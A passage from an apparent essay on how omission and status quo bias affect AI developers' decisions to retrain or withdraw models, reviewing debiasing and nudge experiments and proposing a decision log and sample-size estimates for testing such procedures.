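People who know how a decision turned out tend to think the result was easier to foresee than it was. The testers who disliked HH now look perceptive, but OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers disliked updates that turned out well. Suppose a company makes 50 updates, of which 10 are bad, and its testers have doubts about 8 of the bad ones and 12 of the good ones. Their doubts are justified only 8 times in 20. If the company held back those 20 updates, it would prevent 8 failures and lose or delay 12 improvements. That might be worthwhile, but it is a much closer decision than the HH case suggests.

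Withholding a model creates a different problem, because nobody finds out what would have happened if it had been released. If GPT-6.1 would have been harmless, OpenAI will probably never know. A company that reviews only its visible failures will see the harm from models it released but not the benefits lost by withholding others, and may become too cautious. It could reduce this problem by recording what it expected to happen and continuing to test the withheld model internally.

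The six decisions are also a poor sample because each of them made news. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and its January announcement show that GPT-4o was one of nine models the company removed from ChatGPT in under a month in early 2026. The other eight attracted far less attention. Counting them would make OpenAI look more willing to withdraw models than the long dispute over GPT-4o does.

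The sample is least likely to include the decisions in which omission bias would matter most. A company that considers retraining a harmful model but leaves it unchanged has nothing to announce, and if the harm consists of small effects spread across millions of conversations, reporters may never hear of it. The delay over GPT-4o is public only because OpenAI had tried to remove the model before.

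## How far results from experiments carry over to organisations

No developer has reported using any of these procedures, so recent cases can't show whether they improve decisions. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which individuals make small choices that researchers can score. Large trials outside the laboratory have mostly found modest effects or none, and nobody appears to have run one on decisions to retrain or withdraw an AI model. A developer that adopts a procedure will therefore have to measure whether it works, which could take decades with only a few decisions a year.

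### What researchers have tested

The 100 experiments that Fasolo and colleagues reviewed came from 62 articles published between 1986 and 2022. Half took place in a laboratory.

| | Debiasing | Choice architecture | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 32 | 62 | 6 |
| In the field | 5 | 22 | 2 |
| On groups | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of participants | 232 | 2,254 | 1,741 |

None of the experiments compared debiasing with choice architecture, so the review can't show which works better. It also has little on omission bias and status quo bias, the two biases that matter most here. Its table of more than 40 errors and biases doesn't mention omission bias by name, and it groups status quo bias in a single entry with other biases of inaction, such as inertia. In one of the experiments on inertia, King and colleagues tested a redesigned hospital prescription chart with 29 participants.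 The new chart combined a checklist, warnings and defaults, so the result can't show which of them helped.

Fasolo and colleagues left out experiments in which the best option depended on a person's own preferences. The remaining experiments are easier to score but less like decisions about an AI model, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about how much weight to give the model's possible interests or users' attachment to it.

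In their review, Fasolo and colleagues propose that debiasing suits complex, uncertain and unusual decisions, while choice architecture suits routine ones in which somebody already knows the best option. Nobody has tested this. If they are right, debiasing suits the decision to withdraw a model, but the review's evidence on biases of inaction comes from choice architecture and combined methods. They also suggest using the two in sequence, by first training the people who will design the choice. An AI developer could do this by taking the outside view both when it sets a model's end date and when it decides whether to renew the model.

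### Training people to resist bias

In *Breaking the Status-Quo*, published after the review, Bastian, Fredriks and Englis (2026) directly tested debiasing against status quo bias. They recruited 303 people online and excluded 20 who failed attention checks or did not take the task seriously, leaving 283, about half of whom had started a business. One group read about status quo bias and then reflected on past decisions in which they had repeated an earlier choice without considering alternatives. A second group did the same tasks in reverse order, and a control group described sketches of everyday scenes. Everyone then made three imaginary business decisions.

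The control group chose the status quo in 30% of these decisions, the group that first read about the bias in 19%, and the group that first reflected in 23%. The improvement from reflection is doubtful because its p-value of 0.047 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect a change in only one direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.09.

Bastian and colleagues counted how often people kept the status quo but not how often this was a mistake. A team given the same training might become more willing to withdraw good models as well as bad ones. Participants also made their choices soon after learning that the status quo could mislead them, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The study did not test whether the effect lasts.

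Researchers have run more trials on other biases. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of debiasing training for students, with 10,941 participants. On average, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), a small effect. But every trial had an unclear or high risk of flaws that could distort its result, and it is uncertain whether students apply the training outside the classroom.

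Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether training carries over to a decision when people don't know the two are connected. Business students in Paris spent 80 to 100 minutes playing a detective video game that gave them feedback on their confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In a separate class, each student decided whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and a careful reader of its data will withdraw from the race. Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not.

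The original abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reported that trained students were 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but the current online abstract gives 19%. The lower figure is correct, because the difference of 13.4 percentage points is 19% of the untrained students' rate of 72.2%. The difference is imprecisely estimated, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 25 points.

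The students chose their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed from the start. For example, those who trained early scored higher on a test of careful reasoning. The effect remained when the researchers allowed for this, and it also appeared among the 50 students who played the game within a day of the case. Students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier did about as well as those who had trained 11 days earlier. This is good evidence that training can carry over to a new problem. But the field setting was a classroom, where each student decided alone and nobody lost money by racing.

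In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 military and civilian security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that various statements were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true less than 60% of the time. Before answering, a random subset spent about two minutes reading that earlier officials had been overconfident and would have done better with less certain answers.

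Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The officials who read the information averaged 0.274 and the others 0.291. That is a real improvement for two minutes' work, but both groups did worse on average than someone answering 50% to every question, who would have scored 0.250. Nearly all of the gain came from more cautious forecasts. Each official took only one survey, so the study can't show whether the gain lasted or affected any decision at work.

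The least encouraging results come from businesses. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025), 6,594 American firms, most of them small, forecast their own sales for the next three months. Only 18% of the forecasts came within 10% of actual sales. The researchers tested ways to improve the forecasts in four randomised trials.

| What the firm received | Change in the share of forecasts within 10% |
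|---|---|
| A display of its own recent sales | Up about 2 percentage points |
| A larger reward for accuracy | Up 0.9 points for each extra $100 |
| Practice in forecasting for an invented business | No measurable change |
| Scenarios to consider before forecasting | No measurable change |

None of the four procedures improved accuracy in later surveys. Economists asked to predict the results expected gains at least twice as large as those found, so experts' confidence in a procedure is a poor substitute for testing it.

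The scenario exercise resembles a premortem, but its failure doesn't rule out that premortems help, because most respondents were owners working alone on a survey that took about 10 minutes. A team that spends three hours on a premortem may find problems that such an exercise would miss, as engineers did in the torpedo study.

Training may have helped Friedman's officials but not these owners because the officials learned which way people like them usually err. The students in Paris also received feedback on their own mistakes, whereas the owners practised on an invented business. If that explanation is right, an AI developer should show reviewers how its past forecasts turned out rather than rely on a general course about bias.

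### Changing how people choose

Researchers have tested choice architecture on a much larger scale, usually as "nudges", changes in presentation that leave every option open. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 trials with 23 million people from two of the largest American nudge units, teams that test such changes for governments. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

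DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of this gap. Journals mostly publish successful trials, while the nudge units' sample includes every trial they ran. Most of the remaining gap arises because the units tested different kinds of nudge. A company that tries a nudge it read about in a journal should therefore expect a much smaller effect than the one reported. However, a sunset date changes a default, and neither average isolates the effect of doing that.

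A similar dispute followed a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, which pooled 447 results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for unpublished failures, and the average fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They emphasised that effects vary enormously between nudges, so the average is a poor guide to any particular one.

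Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a reanalysis from September 2026, argues that critics have made too much of the near-zero average. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive. Under the corrections for publication bias, which assume that true effects spread symmetrically around their average, this imbalance implies that researchers left many failures unpublished. The same data could arise if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked well and hardly any backfired. Among positive results alone, the reanalysis estimates an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.60).

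A company can't use that figure to predict the effect of a new nudge, because it leaves out the nudges that failed. If true effects were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, nudges would do no good on average, but the positive effects would still average 0.24. The reanalysis provides convincing evidence that some nudges work, but a company needs to know which ones before it can benefit.

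The meta-analysis also combines very different studies. Its largest effect, 3.08 standard deviations, comes from a cafeteria where customers ate more when they received bigger portions. Replication Index points out that a better measure from the same study gives about 0.80, but neither figure helps anyone decide how to schedule an AI model's withdrawal.

Defaults have a better record than most nudges. Szaszi and colleagues list them among the few exceptions to their warning, citing a 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. But Maier and colleagues' corrected estimates of the average effect of nudges that change the structure of a choice, as defaults do, are only 0.12 or 0.23 standard deviations, depending on the method. Both estimates are compatible with no effect and with a moderate one. A single experiment can also overestimate the effect, as the much smaller effect in the organ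 donation replication suggests.

Fasolo and colleagues describe research suggesting that people follow defaults more readily when they trust the organisation or person that set them. If reviewers suspect that the finance department chose a sunset date to free up machines, they may renew the model out of distrust. The developer can reduce this risk by publishing its reasons for the date internally.

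None of the choice architecture experiments in the review measured whether the effect lasted in an organisation. Hospital orders that expire by default are closer to a sunset date than these experiments are, because professionals use them in real work. In Toronto, the orders' effect on long antibiotic courses faded within a few years.

### Why decisions about models are different

A small average effect is valuable to a government because it reaches so many people. If a letter raises the share of people who renew a document on time by 1.4 percentage points, 14,000 more people in every million renew on time. Anthropic retired only eight models in 2026 up to early December. At eight such decisions a year, an improvement of 1.4 points would change about one decision every nine years, and even the 8.7 points reported in journals would change fewer than one a year.

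Decisions about models also usually involve several people, and nobody can predict from experiments on individuals how a group will respond. Friedman cites research in which discussion reduced individual biases, left them unchanged or made them worse. Groups of people who already agree are especially likely to adopt more extreme views.

Suppose five reviewers vote and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. Training that cuts each person's error rate by a third, to 20%, cuts the majority's by nearly two thirds, to 6%. But if all five follow the most senior person, the group is wrong as often as that person is, and training the other four doesn't change the result. Voting can also make a shared bias worse. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of being wrong, again independently, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Collecting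 the answers reviewers write alone before a discussion is therefore worthwhile even if the company can't afford any training.

People in a company also have interests that most experimental participants lack. A product manager whose bonus depends on usage may argue for renewal without being biased in the psychologist's sense, and no thinking exercise will remove that motive. In the trials by Bloom and colleagues, firms that could earn the highest reward for accuracy were about three quarters less optimistic on average, although their individual forecasts became only slightly more accurate. They could evidently set aside part of their optimism when it cost them money.

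Making somebody answerable for a decision is another way to change incentives. Fasolo and colleagues excluded it from their review because it can reduce some errors, such as overconfidence, but increase others, such as the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones. An executive who must sign a renewal and defend it in writing may therefore think harder about the model but give too much weight to minor points in a long file.

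Some differences favour the company. It can make a procedure compulsory, whereas a government that sends people a letter can't make them read it. Its staff also have more time and better information than someone answering a survey. These advantages could make a procedure work better than it did in experiments, or make it unnecessary because careful staff would have reached the same decision without it.

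### How a developer could measure its own procedure

A developer can have someone outside the product team keep a log of its decisions about models. The log needs only a few entries for each decision.

| Entry | When to make it | What to calculate later |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for each option | Before the decision | Brier score, once the outcome is known |
| Extensions | When someone grants one | Number, length, and whether the work finished by the estimated date |
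| Wrongly left alone | Six months after the decision | Cases where changing or withdrawing the model would have done less harm |
| Wrongly changed or withdrawn | Six months after the decision | Cases where keeping the earlier model would have done less harm |

In the running example, the engineers forecast a 10% chance that retraining fails. Their Brier score is 0.01 if it works and 0.81 if it fails. We can learn almost nothing about their judgement from a single score, because a good forecaster will sometimes be unlucky. Over many retrainings with the same forecast, their average score would settle near 0.09 if the true failure rate were 10% and 0.17 if it were 20%.

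A team can score a forecast of whether retraining will fail only if it retrains the model. If it leaves the model alone, it never finds out, so engineers who are too pessimistic about retraining may go uncorrected. The team should therefore also forecast things it will observe under either decision, such as the rate of harmful answers in three months or the date on which a replacement will pass its tests.

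Friedman's study suggests a quicker check. The officials he studied were overconfident about facts as well as about the future, and researchers can score answers about facts immediately. A developer could ask its engineers 30 or 40 questions about old releases, such as how likely it is that a particular update raised a model's refusal rate. If only 60% of the statements they rate as 90% likely are true, the developer should be wary when they give the next retraining a 90% chance of working.

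It should also ask some questions in two opposite forms. Friedman gave half his participants one version of a question, such as whether one armed group had killed more civilians than another, and gave the rest the reverse. The two average probabilities should have added up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. People tended to overestimate the probability of whichever statement they read. If half the hypothetical team estimates a 90% chance that retraining will work, and the other half estimates a 20% chance that it will fail, the total is also 110%. Splitting the extra 10 points evenly gives a 15% chance of failure, well below the break-even point of 40%.

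A company that extends half its models may have an unrealistic schedule or a good reason each time, so the number of extensions is hard to interpret on its own. It is more useful to know how many times the company extends the same model and how large the gap is between estimated and actual finishing dates. If teams regularly ask for two months and take five, the executive can add three months to the next estimate or refuse the extension.

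To tell whether a decision about retraining or withdrawing a model was wrong, a company has to estimate what would have happened under the other option. If it kept the old weights, it can run both versions on the same sample of users' questions and have graders compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them. If the company withdrew a retrained model that gave harmful answers 1% of the time, and its successor does so 2% of the time, the comparison would reveal the mistake even if no customer complained. It would miss harm that develops over a long conversation, because users' later questions depend on the answers they received.

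The log should record models withdrawn unnecessarily as well as models wrongly kept in use. If it recorded only the second kind of error, a procedure that withdrew every model would have a perfect record. The graders should also note whether the team could have known better at the time, since a sensible decision can turn out badly.

The company can't use the log to score whether a decision wronged the model, but it can record there who raised a welfare objection, what evidence they gave and whether the company kept related promises, such as saving the weights or interviewing the model. Running a retired model again for a comparison is a use of that model, so the company should let staff with welfare concerns comment on the plan.

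### How many decisions a test would need

Suppose 30% of a developer's decisions are wrong, and a procedure would halve this to 15%. The number of decisions needed with the procedure, and again without it, is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A slightly different formula gives 121, so the developer needs about 120 decisions in each group, or 240 altogether. At eight decisions a year, that would take 30 years. Decisions to renew a model count too, so a developer that reviewed many models each year would finish sooner, but probably still too late for the result to be useful.

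A shorter trial could easily mislead the developer. With 40 decisions over five years, 20 in each group, the trial would have at best a one-in-five chance of detecting that the procedure halved errors. There would also be about a one-in-six chance that the decisions made with the procedure contained at least as many errors as the others, which could lead the developer to abandon an effective procedure.

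Testing a procedure takes fewer cases when the outcome is a quantity rather than a right or wrong verdict. For instance, the developer could record the number of days between the first clear evidence of a problem and a signed decision. If this delay averages 60 days, with a standard deviation of 40, and the procedure cuts the average to 30, the developer needs about 28 decisions in each group to detect the difference. But a faster decision isn't necessarily better, so the developer would still have to track both kinds of error.

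Developers also make smaller decisions more often. A company that regularly updates many specialised models might make dozens a year, and it could randomly choose which ones go through the full procedure. However, staff who learn to write two failure stories for one decision may start imagining both failures for the next, even when that decision skips the procedure. The comparison would then understate the procedure's benefit. Introducing the procedure to different teams at different times, in random order, would reduce this problem.

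Ten developers that each make eight decisions a year could collect records of 240 decisions in three years if they pooled their logs. They would first have to agree on what counts as a wrong decision and apply the same test to models with different uses. They would also have to disclose mistakes that users never noticed. An outside body could hold the records and publish only the totals, but a company facing lawsuits might still refuse to write down that it should have withdrawn a model sooner.
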